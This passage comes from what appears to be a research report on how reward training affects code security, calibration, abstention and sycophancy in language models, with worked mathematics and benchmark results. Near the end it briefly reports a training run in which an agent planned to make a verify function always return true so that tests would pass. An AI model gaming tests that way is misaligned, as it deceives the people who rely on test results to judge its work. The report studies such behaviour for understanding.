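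Small models are the clearest evidence that abstention and capability are separate. Artificial Analysis finds that accuracy rises strongly with size among open-weight models. But a model with 1.7 billion parameters has the third-lowest hallucination rate on its current leaderboard, at 8%, and a model with about 1 billion had the lowest in its earlier results, at 1%. Such models avoid false answers by declining nearly every question they would get wrong, and probably many they would get right.

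These results partly support Kalai and colleagues. AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers, and by June 2026 it counted towards Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, so companies had a new reason to train models to abstain. Google and xAI may have responded to it, but the timing and the scores can't prove that. Anthropic raised its net score without reducing its hallucination rate, which shows that a benchmark can penalise wrong answers and still reward knowledge more than abstention.

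### How much abstention depends on the prompt

A low rate of abstention may be a default that the user can change. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. When a model abstained, they asked for its best guess anyway, which showed whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer.

They gave GPT-5 mini three prompts. The first contained only the question. The second included an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The third included a request for the model's confidence, a list of principles such as truthfulness, and a scoring rule of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 70% confident. The last two columns show scores per 100 questions under the 1-point and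 3-point penalties described earlier.

| Prompt | Answered | Right | Wrong | Score, 1-point penalty | Score, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 45% | 52% | −6 | −110 |
| "I don't know" allowed | 29% | 23% | 6% | +16 | +3 |
| Confidence, principles and payoffs | 56% | 36% | 20% | +16 | −24 |

Allowing the model to abstain cut wrong answers from 52% to 6% of questions, but the model also withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. The third prompt kept 81% of the correct answers but let through more errors. It also improved calibration, giving GPT-5 mini an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.17 when the model was only asked for its confidence.

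The effect varied greatly between models. When Zong and colleagues allowed "I don't know", Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, while the older Llama 3 8B answered almost none. If two releases abstain at different rates, the difference may therefore come as much from how they respond to the prompt as from how well they recognize what they know. Training is a more lasting solution because developers can directly reward models for stating their confidence accurately.

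### Do models know when their own code is insecure?

If a model could tell when its code was insecure, a developer could review only the programs it flagged. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next could do this. The models wrote 36,000 programs for 100 security-sensitive Python tasks. In a separate request, each model estimated the probability that its program was secure. The researchers then checked the programs with functional and security tests.

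| Model | ECE | Secure and working | High confidence but failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.46 | 12–15% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.25 | 16–17% | 18% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.41 | 5–7% | 38% |

The last column shows the share of all programs that failed the tests even though the model gave them at least an 80% chance of being secure. A developer who reviewed only the programs rated below 80% would have missed the faults in about a third of all GPT-4o-mini's programs.

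However, the study probably exaggerates overconfidence about security. It counts a program as secure only if it also works, but the model was prompted to assume that the program worked. A model could therefore judge the security of a broken program correctly and still count as overconfident. Calibration improved when Siddiq and colleagues excluded programs that failed the functional tests, which suggests that this problem affected the results.

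It also complicates one of the paper's conclusions, that models judge security more reliably than functionality. ECE was higher for functionality than for security, at 0.42 to 0.78. But fewer programs were both secure and working than were working, so the models could have had lower error on security only because they stated lower confidence. When most programs fail, lower confidence improves calibration even if the model cannot tell a secure program from an insecure one.

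Other ways of measuring confidence were no more dependable. The probabilities that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini assigned to their own code as they wrote it gave an ECE of about 0.80. When GPT-4o-mini listed possible vulnerabilities before giving a number, its average overconfidence ranged from 3 to 55 points, depending on how random its output was set to be. Using the share of 20 programs for the same task that passed the tests as the confidence score gave an ECE near zero, but only because the score came from the test results themselves. All 20 programs also got the same score, so it could not show which ones to review.

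Calibration was much worse on a second set of 125 tasks, in which the models had to repair known vulnerabilities in real projects. ECE was 0.70 to 0.73, and 70% to 83% of the patches failed despite high confidence. The paper gives two conflicting baselines for the single-function tasks, such as 0.25 and 0.16 for Gemini, but the results on real projects are far worse than either. Some of the difference may again come from patches that did not work. The study did not compare model sizes or generations, and none of its three models was a flagship when it appeared, so it is still unknown whether newer models judge the security of their own code better.

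## What does optimising for passing tests do to the qualities that tests ignore?

In the simplest mathematical account of reward training, optimising for passing tests makes passing programs more common, but the share of them that is secure stays the same. The share of all programs that is secure can rise or fall, depending on whether secure programs pass more often than insecure ones. Some economic models instead predict that the ignored quality declines, but they assume that it and test results depend on the same limited resource. Few experiments have checked either prediction on code.

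### Training as reweighting

Picture a list of every program that a model might write for one task, with the probability of each. An idealised form of reward training changes these probabilities to raise the average reward, but with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new, starting)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only when they are identical. A larger β weakens the penalty, so β represents how strongly training optimises for reward.

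The solution multiplies each program's probability by exp(βr), where r is the program's reward, and then rescales:

new probability = starting probability × exp(βr) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a short proof that no other distribution does as well. For any candidate distribution, the objective works out to

(1/β) log Z − (1/β) × KL(candidate, reweighted)

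The first term is the same for every candidate, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when the candidate is the reweighted distribution.

When the reward comes from functional tests, r is 1 for a program that passes and 0 for one that fails. At β = 1, training increases the probability of each passing program relative to any failing one by a factor of about 2.7.

### When an ignored quality rises or falls

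Let z be any quality of a program, for example 1 if it is secure and 0 if it is not. After training, the average of z is

E_β[z] = E₀[z exp(βr)] / E₀[exp(βr)]

where E₀ is an average over the starting model's programs and E_β is an average over the trained model's. Differentiating the fraction shows how fast the average changes as β increases:

dE_β[z]/dβ = E_β[zr] − E_β[z] × E_β[r] = Cov_β(z, r)

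Optimising for a reward changes the average level of a quality according to the covariance of the two, even when the reward ignores that quality. The quality rises if it and the reward tend to occur together, falls if one tends to occur without the other, and stays level if they are uncorrelated. The average reward can never fall, because the reward's covariance with itself is its variance, which is never negative.

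For a pass/fail reward, the covariance has a simple form. If p is the pass rate,

Cov(z, r) = p(1 − p) × (secure share of passing programs − secure share of failing programs)

Optimising for passing tests lowers overall security if passing programs are less secure than failing ones. This might be the case if security checks sometimes break a program, or if some failing programs are secure only because they do very little.

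Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used the same mathematics in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to study the tendency of models to endorse a user's mistaken belief. They showed that training on a reward learned from human preferences makes a model more sycophantic when agreeable answers are over-represented among its high-reward answers. In their experiments, the difference in reward between answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected them predicted whether the model would become more or less sycophantic.

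They also pointed out that training has little to amplify when the starting model almost always or almost never behaves in a certain way. This may be relevant to log injection, which models almost never prevent unless asked. If nearly all of a model's programs for a task contain the same weakness, reweighting them can't reduce it much, regardless of how the weakness correlates with passing the tests.

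With graded rewards, the direction of change can reverse as β grows, because rare outputs with very high rewards come to dominate. This can't happen with a pass/fail reward on a single task, because the two secure shares in the formula never change.

### Why the secure share of working programs stays fixed

Training multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor, exp(β)/Z, so the ratio of secure to insecure programs among those that pass stays the same, however large β becomes. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) proves more generally that reweighting by reward doesn't change the relative probabilities of outputs with the same reward.

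Suppose that 20% of the starting model's programs for a task pass and are secure, 30% pass and are insecure, 30% fail and are secure, and 20% fail and are insecure. Half of the programs pass and half are secure, so the covariance between passing and being secure is 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.05. The table shows what happens as β increases.

| β | Working and secure | Working and insecure | Failing and secure | Failing and insecure | Secure overall | Secure among working |
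|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 29% | 44% | 16% | 11% | 45% | 40% |
| 2 | 35% | 53% | 7% | 5% | 42% | 40% |
| 4 | 39% | 59% | 1% | 1% | 40% | 40% |

Overall security falls from 50% towards 40%, because the failing programs, which were more secure, disappear. The share of attempts that are both working and secure nearly doubles, as does the functionality-security gap, which grows from 30 points to 59. But the conditional vulnerability rate stays at 60%, so a developer who discards failing programs and ships the rest would ship the same proportion of vulnerable ones as before.

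Choosing among several attempts has the same effect. If the developer draws four programs from the starting model and keeps a random one that passes, the chance of getting a working program rises from 50% to 94%, but the chance that it is secure is still 40%.

Endor Labs' results for some Claude models show a similar pattern. From Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, far more solutions worked, but the share of them that were insecure stayed the same. That fits the theory but doesn't confirm it, since much else could have changed between those releases.

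The fixed ratio also applies to honesty. Suppose a model answers a factual question correctly 30% of the time, answers wrongly 50% and abstains 20%. Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing because it scores wrong answers and abstentions both as zero. At β = 2, the model answers correctly 76% of the time, answers wrongly 17% and abstains 7%. Right answers have replaced the same share of wrong answers as of abstentions, so there are still five wrong answers for every two abstentions. On any one question, pure reweighting would therefore leave the hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis reports unchanged.

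### The same equation in evolutionary biology

Biologists know this result as the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. It describes how the average of a trait z changes from one generation to the next:

average(w) × Δ average(z) = Cov(w, z) + average(w × Δz)

Here w is an organism's fitness, or number of offspring. The covariance measures selection, in which a trait spreads if the organisms that have it leave more offspring. The last term covers differences between parents and offspring, such as those caused by mutation.

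In reward training, programs take the place of organisms and exp(βr) takes the place of fitness. The last term is zero because reweighting changes how common each program is but leaves its contents unchanged. In the example above, at β = 1, the covariance of fitness and security is −0.086 and average fitness is 1.859. Dividing the covariance by average fitness gives −0.046, the fall from 50% to 45% in the table. Shapira and colleagues' exact formula for the change in a behaviour is this equation without its last term.

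The comparison also suggests what the idealised account leaves out. Populations evolve partly through mutation and through chance, and so do models in training.

### Where the idealisation fails

The formula assumes that training can adjust the probability of each program separately. A real model produces all its programs from one set of parameters, so an update that makes one program more likely affects many others. Shapira and colleagues present the formula as an idealisation, which practical algorithms approximate only if they run nearly to completion on a flexible enough model. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving AI-written code, reports that secure and insecure programs often differ in only a few fragments of text. Rewarding an insecure program therefore makes most of the text of its secure counterpart more likely. It may also strengthen an insecure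 habit that carries over to other tasks.

The way an algorithm updates the model can also change the ratio. Imagine a tiny model that can write only four programs, one for each category in the example, and has a separate adjustable score for each. The probability of each program is proportional to exp(score). The most basic reinforcement learning update changes each score by

probability × (reward − average reward)

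The working, insecure program gains 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the working, secure one gains 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. After one full step, the secure share of working programs drops from 40% to 38.8%. The insecure program gained more because it was more common to begin with. If the secure program had been more common, its share would have risen. Training of this kind can therefore strengthen whichever default the model started with, even though the tests score the two equally. Other algorithms have other biases. Kadam describes research showing that GRPO, a widely used method, makes responses longer, especially incorrect ones.

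The fixed ratio also holds only within a single task, while benchmarks pool results from many tasks. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at each of two tasks, security is unrelated to passing within each task, and training continues until every attempt passes.

| Task | Secure share | Working before | Working and secure before | Working after | Working and secure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 90 | 54 | 100 | 60 |
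| Hard | 20% | 10 | 2 | 100 | 20 |
| Both | 40% | 100 | 56 | 200 | 80 |

The overall share of working programs that are secure falls from 56% to 40%, even though the share for each task hasn't changed. This happens because most of the new working programs are for the hard task, where a smaller share are secure. If secure programs had been more common on the hard task than on the other one, the overall share would have risen.

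Pooling can also give the wrong sign for the covariance. Before training, passing and security are positively correlated across the 200 attempts, with a pooled covariance of +0.08, because the easy task has more of both. But overall security stays at 40% after training, because the covariance within each task is zero. Shapira and colleagues' result for many prompts accordingly averages the covariances within prompts. A correlation between functionality and security across a whole benchmark doesn't show that training on one will improve the other.

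Finally, training can reinforce only the programs that the model produces. In Amazon's coding stage, the model learned nothing from a problem when all 64 of its programs for that problem received the same reward. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) measured the effect of such missing signals by training models to write programs that come with a mathematical proof of correctness. The verified success rate on code generation was 71.0% with a pass/fail reward and 93.5% with a reward that also gave credit for proving part of what was required. On a second task, annotation repair, the two rewards produced similar rates, at 75.2% and 76.7%.

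Security has a similar problem when secure solutions are rare. If only one attempt in a hundred is both working and secure, a batch of 64 has a 53% chance of containing none, in which case the update reinforces only insecure solutions. Batches that contain a secure solution will reinforce it, so the effects may balance on average, but over many updates a rare secure solution can disappear by chance. Exploration can improve security if training leads the model to a new kind of solution that happens to be more secure. The idealised account rules out both this chance loss and the discovery of new kinds of solution.

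### Why economic models predict a decline

Economists studied a version of this problem long before language models existed. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts when only some of them are measurable. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. The argument runs as follows:

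1. A teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which they do not.
2. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance.
3. The teacher puts more effort into each activity until a further unit would cost more than it earns. Teaching thinking earns no bonus, but the teacher does some anyway, because a certain amount of work is enjoyable.
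4. A bigger bonus increases the effort spent on basic skills.
5. If both activities draw on the same time and attention, this makes teaching thinking more costly, so the teacher does less of it.

The last effect depends on how the two kinds of effort interact. Let C₁₂ be the amount by which an extra unit of effort on basic skills raises the cost of the next unit of effort on thinking. Let C₂₂ be the amount by which an extra unit of effort on thinking raises that same cost. Each unit of effort that the bonus adds to basic skills changes effort on thinking by −C₁₂/C₂₂. If the activities compete, C₁₂ is positive and effort on thinking falls. If they are independent, C₁₂ is zero and effort on thinking stays the same. If they support each other, C₁₂ is negative and effort on thinking rises.

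Leaving aside the teacher's dislike of risk, the best bonus is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of an extra unit of effort on basic skills and on thinking. Suppose effort on thinking is worth twice as much as effort on basic skills, and each unit added to basic skills displaces half a unit of thinking. The best bonus is then 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The school should pay a fixed wage, even if its test of basic skills is perfectly accurate.

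Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered an extreme case, a building contractor who is willing to work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee and does not mind how they are divided between speed and care. Without a bonus, the contractor will divide them as the homeowner wishes. Even the smallest bonus for finishing on time moves all the effort to speed. If the job is worthless without care, the homeowner should offer no bonus.

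Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reached a similar conclusion about AI systems without assuming anything about effort or wages. They described the world as a list of attributes and assumed that people want more of each. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all increase indefinitely. The system keeps finding ways to increase its reward, which depends on only some of the attributes.

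Their first theorem shows that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, reducing it slightly would free resources that the system could use to increase a rewarded attribute. That would raise the reward, so the process could not have settled.

They illustrated the model with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, but reward only the first two. The sum of the four attributes measures how good the outcome is, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The table follows one possible path, with illustrative starting values and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

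| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the outcome improves along with the reward, because revenue and engagement started so low. After the midpoint, the reward keeps rising while the outcome gets worse. A second theorem gives conditions under which the outcome eventually becomes arbitrarily bad. Roughly, pushing any attribute too far must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low.

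### What separates a flat quality from a falling one

The theories give different answers mainly because they assume different things about scarcity. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the unmeasured activity declines only if it competes with the measured one. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, every attribute uses up some of a shared resource. They also show that if the system can hold the omitted attributes constant, every increase in the reward is a real improvement. Reweighting involves no such competition, because any two programs that pass receive the same reward.

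A pass/fail test also weakens the argument for decline. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that more of a rewarded attribute always brings more reward, but a program that already passes every test can't earn any more, so removing its security checks gains nothing. Optimisation favours removing them only if they make the program less likely to pass, or if the reward also depends on something they increase, such as running time or length.

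Making code secure often takes very little extra code. Preventing log injection took one extra line in the example at the start of the report, and using the safe YAML parser took one extra argument. Wu and colleagues' one-sentence reminder made GPT-5.6 Sol's code much more secure with almost no loss of functionality. Security and functionality were therefore probably not competing much on those tasks, so optimising for passing tests does not inevitably make code less secure.

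Maintainability may involve more of a trade-off. When Orlanski and colleagues told agents to avoid bad coding habits, the agents passed all the tests less often. The drop was small, but a trade-off is plausible because restructuring a program can take work and risk breaking it. Tidy code also helps mainly with later changes, and a test of the current version can't reward that benefit.

The reweighting account also covers competition between security and passing tests, which appears as a negative covariance. If security checks sometimes cause programs to fail, overall security will fall, as it did in the example, but the share of working programs that are secure will stay the same on each task. That share can fall only through something the idealisation leaves out, such as an insecure habit spreading through shared parameters or the model discovering new, less secure ways to pass.

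### What experiments have measured

Few studies have measured a quality before and after training a model on test results alone. Kadam found that, of 124 studies that trained models to improve code quality, 114 measured correctness but only 15 measured any quality that the training did not target. Kadam's own reinforcement learning run rewarded programs for both passing tests and avoiding static analysis warnings, so it can't show the effect of rewarding test results alone.

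In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with three different rewards: unit tests only, program analysis only, or both. Models rewarded only for passing unit tests wrote code that worked well but suffered "a notable decline in security quality". Using only program analysis as the reward made the code safer, but it worked less often.

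This supports the concern that test-based training can make code less secure, but it doesn't settle which theory is right. The experiment compared rewards, so part of the difference may come from the benefit of rewarding security rather than the harm of leaving it out. A decline across all programs could also occur simply because passing programs are less secure than failing ones. The decline would have to appear among working programs on the same task to contradict the fixed ratio.

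Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) report a smaller effect in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*. Training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, lowered one of their security scores by 2.0% compared with the baseline. They attribute this to the lack of an explicit safety objective. The result is weak evidence about functional tests in particular, because a change this small could easily depend on the details of the training run, and PPO can optimise any reward.

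*RLPF* (2026) similarly argues that rewards based only on correctness help models pass tests but do not teach them to prefer faster correct programs. The fixed ratio predicts this, since a slow program and a fast one earn the same reward if both pass.

Training on tests can also produce programs that pass without doing what the user wanted. Kadam cites a training run at a leading AI company in which an agent planned to "circumvent the tests by making verify always return true". Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a human equivalent from 1989, when a teacher in South Carolina gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. A program that handles only the tested cases counts as correct, but it is useless to build on. Kadam found no study that measured how such behaviour, or the tendency towards longer responses, affects code quality.

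The clearest before-and-after evidence concerns honesty rather than code. Kirichenko and colleagues found that Tülu 3 abstained less often on unanswerable questions after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. If training had only reweighted the answers to each question separately, the ratio of made-up answers to abstentions should have stayed the same, because an unanswerable question has no right answer to displace the abstentions. More likely, training on questions with definite answers strengthened a general habit of answering, which carried over to questions without them. If the same happens with code, an insecure habit that helps or merely accompanies success on training tasks could spread to programs that the tests never covered.

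## Why do some unrewarded qualities improve anyway?

Functional tests can improve a quality by accident if carelessness about it tends to make programs fail. Otherwise, a model mostly keeps the habits it learned from human code, so it does well where the secure way to write something is also the usual way. Most models now avoid SQL injection and weak encryption, where safe methods are standard practice. They still write unchecked text into log files, and coding agents almost never withhold data unless the specification tells them to.

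### Copying people's mistakes

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's code depends heavily on the code in its prompt. They tested Codex, an early coding model, on 158 short Python problems. Some prompts began with three correct solutions to other problems, and others with three solutions that each contained a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the difference grew with model size. A comment telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

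*Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that the larger models wrote more correct code than the smaller ones, even after buggy examples. They improved faster without the bugs, so the gap between their performance with and without bugs widened. Buggy code often comes before more buggy code, and models that predict text better are also better at picking up that pattern. Chen and colleagues expected the problem to persist and probably get worse with further scaling.

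Finishing a program that already contains a mistake is harder still. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports that four small models had success rates of 41% to 55% when the code they had to complete contained no potential bug, and 0.5% to 3% when it did. Imitation explains only part of this drop, because the models also had to notice the problem and work around it.

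These are old models, but newer ones still copy common mistakes when they continue a file. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, took one-line bugs and their fixes from open-source Java projects and gave pretrained models the code before each line. All the models tested, from 3 to 15 billion parameters, wrote the buggy version far more often than the fixed one.

The researchers also searched the models' main source of training code for the buggy and fixed versions of each line. In 67% of cases they found neither, and when they found only one, it was more often the fix. The models were even more likely to write a bug that was in the training data, but a fix in the data helped only slightly. Memorisation is therefore only part of the explanation. Every line in the collection is one that a programmer got wrong, so the code before it had already led one person to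 make the mistake. A model trained to imitate programmers will often make the same mistake, but this doesn't show that models make more mistakes than people overall. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) similarly finds that bugs in generated code often resemble common human errors, and that larger models make fewer mistakes of some kinds.

The evidence on security is less direct. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers on the quality of training data and generated code, ten of which linked vulnerable training code to insecure output. One paper identified 19,944 files in public code collections for which a newer version fixes a known vulnerability. Such audits show that models have insecure code to learn from, but not how much it affects their output. The controlled experiment in this group used deliberately planted malicious examples,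 which are quite different from ordinary careless mistakes. The evidence on correctness is better. In one experiment, removing non-compiling code from the pretraining data, with everything else held constant, made the model's code more correct.

Models can also learn good practices by imitating human code. He, Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which generated code was at least as robust as human code in 94.2% of the cases compared, perhaps because the models had learned from their training data to check inputs. In another study, programs by the most efficient open model took 2.59 times as long to run as the reference solutions. The researchers suggest this is because highly efficient solutions are rare in training data. Neither study tested its explanation, but both fit the idea that generated code starts out strong in qualities that are common in human code.

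### Copying people's misconceptions

Models can imitate false beliefs in the same way. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, which is true but unhelpful. The largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The largest models were generally the least truthful. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant.

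The test's design exaggerated this trend. Irrelevant answers counted as truthful, which favoured small models, and the researchers had removed many questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which did not allow irrelevant answers, and the trend appeared in model families that were not used to choose the questions. On similarly worded questions that did not involve misconceptions, larger models did better. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) found that the scores of Pythia, a family of open models, also fell as pretraining continued, and fell faster in the larger models.

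According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the pretrained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but it improved greatly after post-training on human feedback. OpenAI had not checked whether the post-training data included TruthfulQA questions, so the improvement may be inflated.

Post-training does not always help. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that it lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by an average of 25% in the models tested, mostly because of the initial training on example answers rather than the preference training that followed. The effect presumably depends on which answers the examples and ratings favour. GPT-4's improvement appeared mainly after OpenAI had trained the model on people's judgements of its answers, so it is poor evidence that truthfulness comes with scale.

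TruthfulQA also fails to separate honesty from knowledge, because a model that repeats a misconception may not know the right answer. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems* introduced MASK, which checks whether a model's statements match its own beliefs, and found that larger models were not necessarily more honest. A forum post, *Smarter Models Lie Less*, reports a weak correlation between capability and not lying on MASK. But the post also notes that the leaderboard gives credit for any answer that isn't a lie, so models could also raise their scores by becoming more evasive.

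### Why models avoid some weaknesses and not others

Models avoid some security weaknesses far more often than others, which an average doesn't show. In Veracode's 2026 results, models avoided weak encryption 87% of the time and SQL injection 83%, but cross-site scripting only 15% and log injection 12%. Wu and colleagues found a similar spread for coding agents. The table combines the results of all six agents when the task did not mention security.

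| Type of weakness | Working and secure | What the code has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 34.3% | Stay within the memory it is allowed to use |
| Paths and files | 24.3% | Keep file access within the permitted folder |
| Injection | 23.9% | Stop input from running as a command or code |
| Deserialization | 19.0% | Limit what imported data can create |
| Access control | 18.3% | Decide who may do what |
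| Input validation | 14.6% | Decide which inputs to reject |
| Server-side request forgery | 2.4% | Decide which addresses the server may contact |
| Information exposure | 0.7% | Decide which data to withhold |

The last figure is one success in 144 attempts. Wu and colleagues explain the order by how much the programmer has to know. A bounds check, which stops a program from reading past the end of a list, depends only on the code nearby, and careful programmers include one without being asked. Deciding which data to withhold depends on how people will use the program and who might attack it, which the specification doesn't describe.

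Functional tests may also reward memory safety indirectly. A program without a bounds check may crash on an ordinary short input and fail its test, whereas a web page that reveals too much can still pass. Under the covariance rule from the previous section, training on tests would then improve memory safety but would not reduce information exposure. Wu and colleagues did not test this, but they found that a general reminder about security helped with some types of vulnerability much more than others. With the reminder, three of the four models reached about 50% on memory safety, paths and deserialization, but stayed near the bottom on information exposure and request forgery.

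Log injection doesn't fit this explanation. Preventing it takes one line of code, requires no knowledge of who uses the program and does no harm if the text was already safe. The same is true of HTTP response splitting, in which an attacker uses line breaks to add content to a web server's reply. Yet Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the share of working programs with these two weaknesses stayed near the maximum for almost every model they tested on CWEval.

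A better predictor seems to be whether the usual way of writing the code is already secure. The standard defence against SQL injection is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's input separately and replaces the unsafe method instead of adding a step. With log files, the usual method is to write the message as it is, and the defence is an extra step that the task doesn't require.

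Comparing how the same models handle the same weakness in different programming languages supports this view. One CWEval weakness involves signed web tokens, which prove who a user is. A program should accept only the signing algorithm it expects. Python's library requires the programmer to name the algorithm before reading a token, and only 4% of working Python programs were insecure, compared with 73% in Go and 71% in C. Python did worse on unsafe parsing of YAML files, where 80% of its working programs were insecure, mostly because they used an unsafe option that the prompt had already imported. JavaScript's library is safe by default, and none of the working JavaScript programs were insecure. Some of these figures rest on only one or two tasks, so the exact percentages mean little, but Santos de Moura and colleagues inspected samples of the programs and found that the libraries' requirements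 and defaults accounted for the difference.

The type of weakness also explains why C has the worst results on one benchmark and the best on another. Its poor results on CWEval came mainly from path traversal and cross-site scripting. In Wu and colleagues' tests, almost all of the C tasks were about memory safety, so agents wrote secure, working code in C 30% of the time, more often than in any other language.

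Models' coding habits can improve over time. Chen and colleagues found in 2021 that Codex models often chose clearly insecure encryption settings, with no clear trend across a tenfold range of sizes. In Veracode's tests, models' scores for encryption and SQL injection rose until around late 2024 and have been flat since. The company suggested in its October 2025 update that newer training data may contain fewer SQL injection flaws, which would explain part of the improvement.

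### Is cross-site scripting beyond current models?

Veracode explains the low scores differently. A parameterised query is safer whatever the data, so a model can learn it as a fixed pattern. But to prevent cross-site scripting or log injection, Veracode argues, the model has to know whether a variable contains outside input, and it may not be able to tell from a single function. The company concludes that more training data will not solve this problem, which it calls "an architectural limitation".

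Results on CWEval contradict this for cross-site scripting. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that OpenAI's flagship eliminated the weakness from its working programs. MiniMax's came close and DeepSeek's improved sharply, while Qwen's weakness rate stayed at the maximum. All of these models also wrote one function at a time. A model that succeeds on CWEval could still fail on Veracode's tasks, which give it less information, but some current models can evidently avoid the weakness.

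Veracode's own scores are further evidence of this. GPT-5 Mini scored 72%, or about 57 of the 80 tasks. Even if it got all 40 tasks on SQL injection and encryption right, it must also have got at least 17 of the 40 on cross-site scripting and log injection right. That is more than 40%, about three times the average for all models.

Preventing log injection also doesn't require the model to know where the data came from. A programmer can replace line breaks in every message, which is as much a fixed pattern as using a parameterised query. Preventing cross-site scripting is less simple, because escaping text for a web page twice can garble it. Santos de Moura and colleagues likewise argue that log injection is "not a limit of capability", because GPT-5 used the same kind of step to prevent HTTP response splitting in more than half of its working programs. This evidence is suggestive, but none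 of the models they tested reliably prevented log injection itself.

Missing context is an obstacle to decisions such as which data to keep private, but more context may not be enough. The agents in Wu and colleagues' study could read the rest of the project and still almost never protected against information exposure.

### When newer models get worse

Some newer models have lost good habits that older ones had. One CWEval task involves searching a text for something the user supplies. Earlier flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain text search, while the newest ones treat the user's search as a regular expression, a small language for describing patterns. In Python, the difference looks like this:

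```python
if query in text:             # plain search
if re.search(query, text):    # regular expression
```

Both versions find an ordinary word, so a functional test may well accept either. But an attacker who controls both the pattern and the text can make the second version run almost indefinitely. For example, the pattern `(a+)+$` looks for groups of the letter `a` at the end of the text. If the text is thirty `a`s followed by an exclamation mark, there is no match, but a typical search program tries all of the more than 500 million ways to divide the `a`s into groups before it fails. Each extra `a` doubles that number.

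The regular expression is the more flexible solution, so a model might learn to prefer it for good reasons. Santos de Moura and colleagues leave open whether training favours such general methods. They also found several other regressions:

- OpenAI's newest models sometimes read outside the permitted memory, which GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never did on these tasks.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of integer overflow (numbers too large for the space reserved for them) of any model in the newest generation, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none.
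- DeepSeek's newest models parsed untrusted data unsafely in nearly every working program.

With so few tasks per weakness, one changed habit can produce a large regression. The result for regular expressions is more convincing because the same change appeared in models from three companies. Functional tests don't favor a secure habit over an insecure alternative that also passes, so a model can lose the habit while its overall security improves.

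### Why GPT-5's code became more secure

OpenAI's models improved sharply with GPT-5 on both Veracode's tests and CWEval. This could be spillover, meaning a side effect of training for something else, or OpenAI could have trained the model to write secure code without announcing it.

The other results are hard to reconcile with the idea that security improves as a by-product of general coding ability. In Veracode's data, models specialised for coding averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%. Santos de Moura and colleagues examined 16 weaknesses closely. On six of them, Qwen 3 Coder, a coding specialist, was clearly the least secure of Qwen's three flagships, and the next version recovered on all six. If security simply followed ability, Google's models should have made a similar leap, and GPT-5.6 Sol should have improved on GPT-5.

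Reasoning probably helped GPT-5 on Veracode's test, since the version that does not reason scored much lower. But reasoning can't have been enough by itself, because o4 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro also reason and both scored 59%, compared with 70% for GPT-5.

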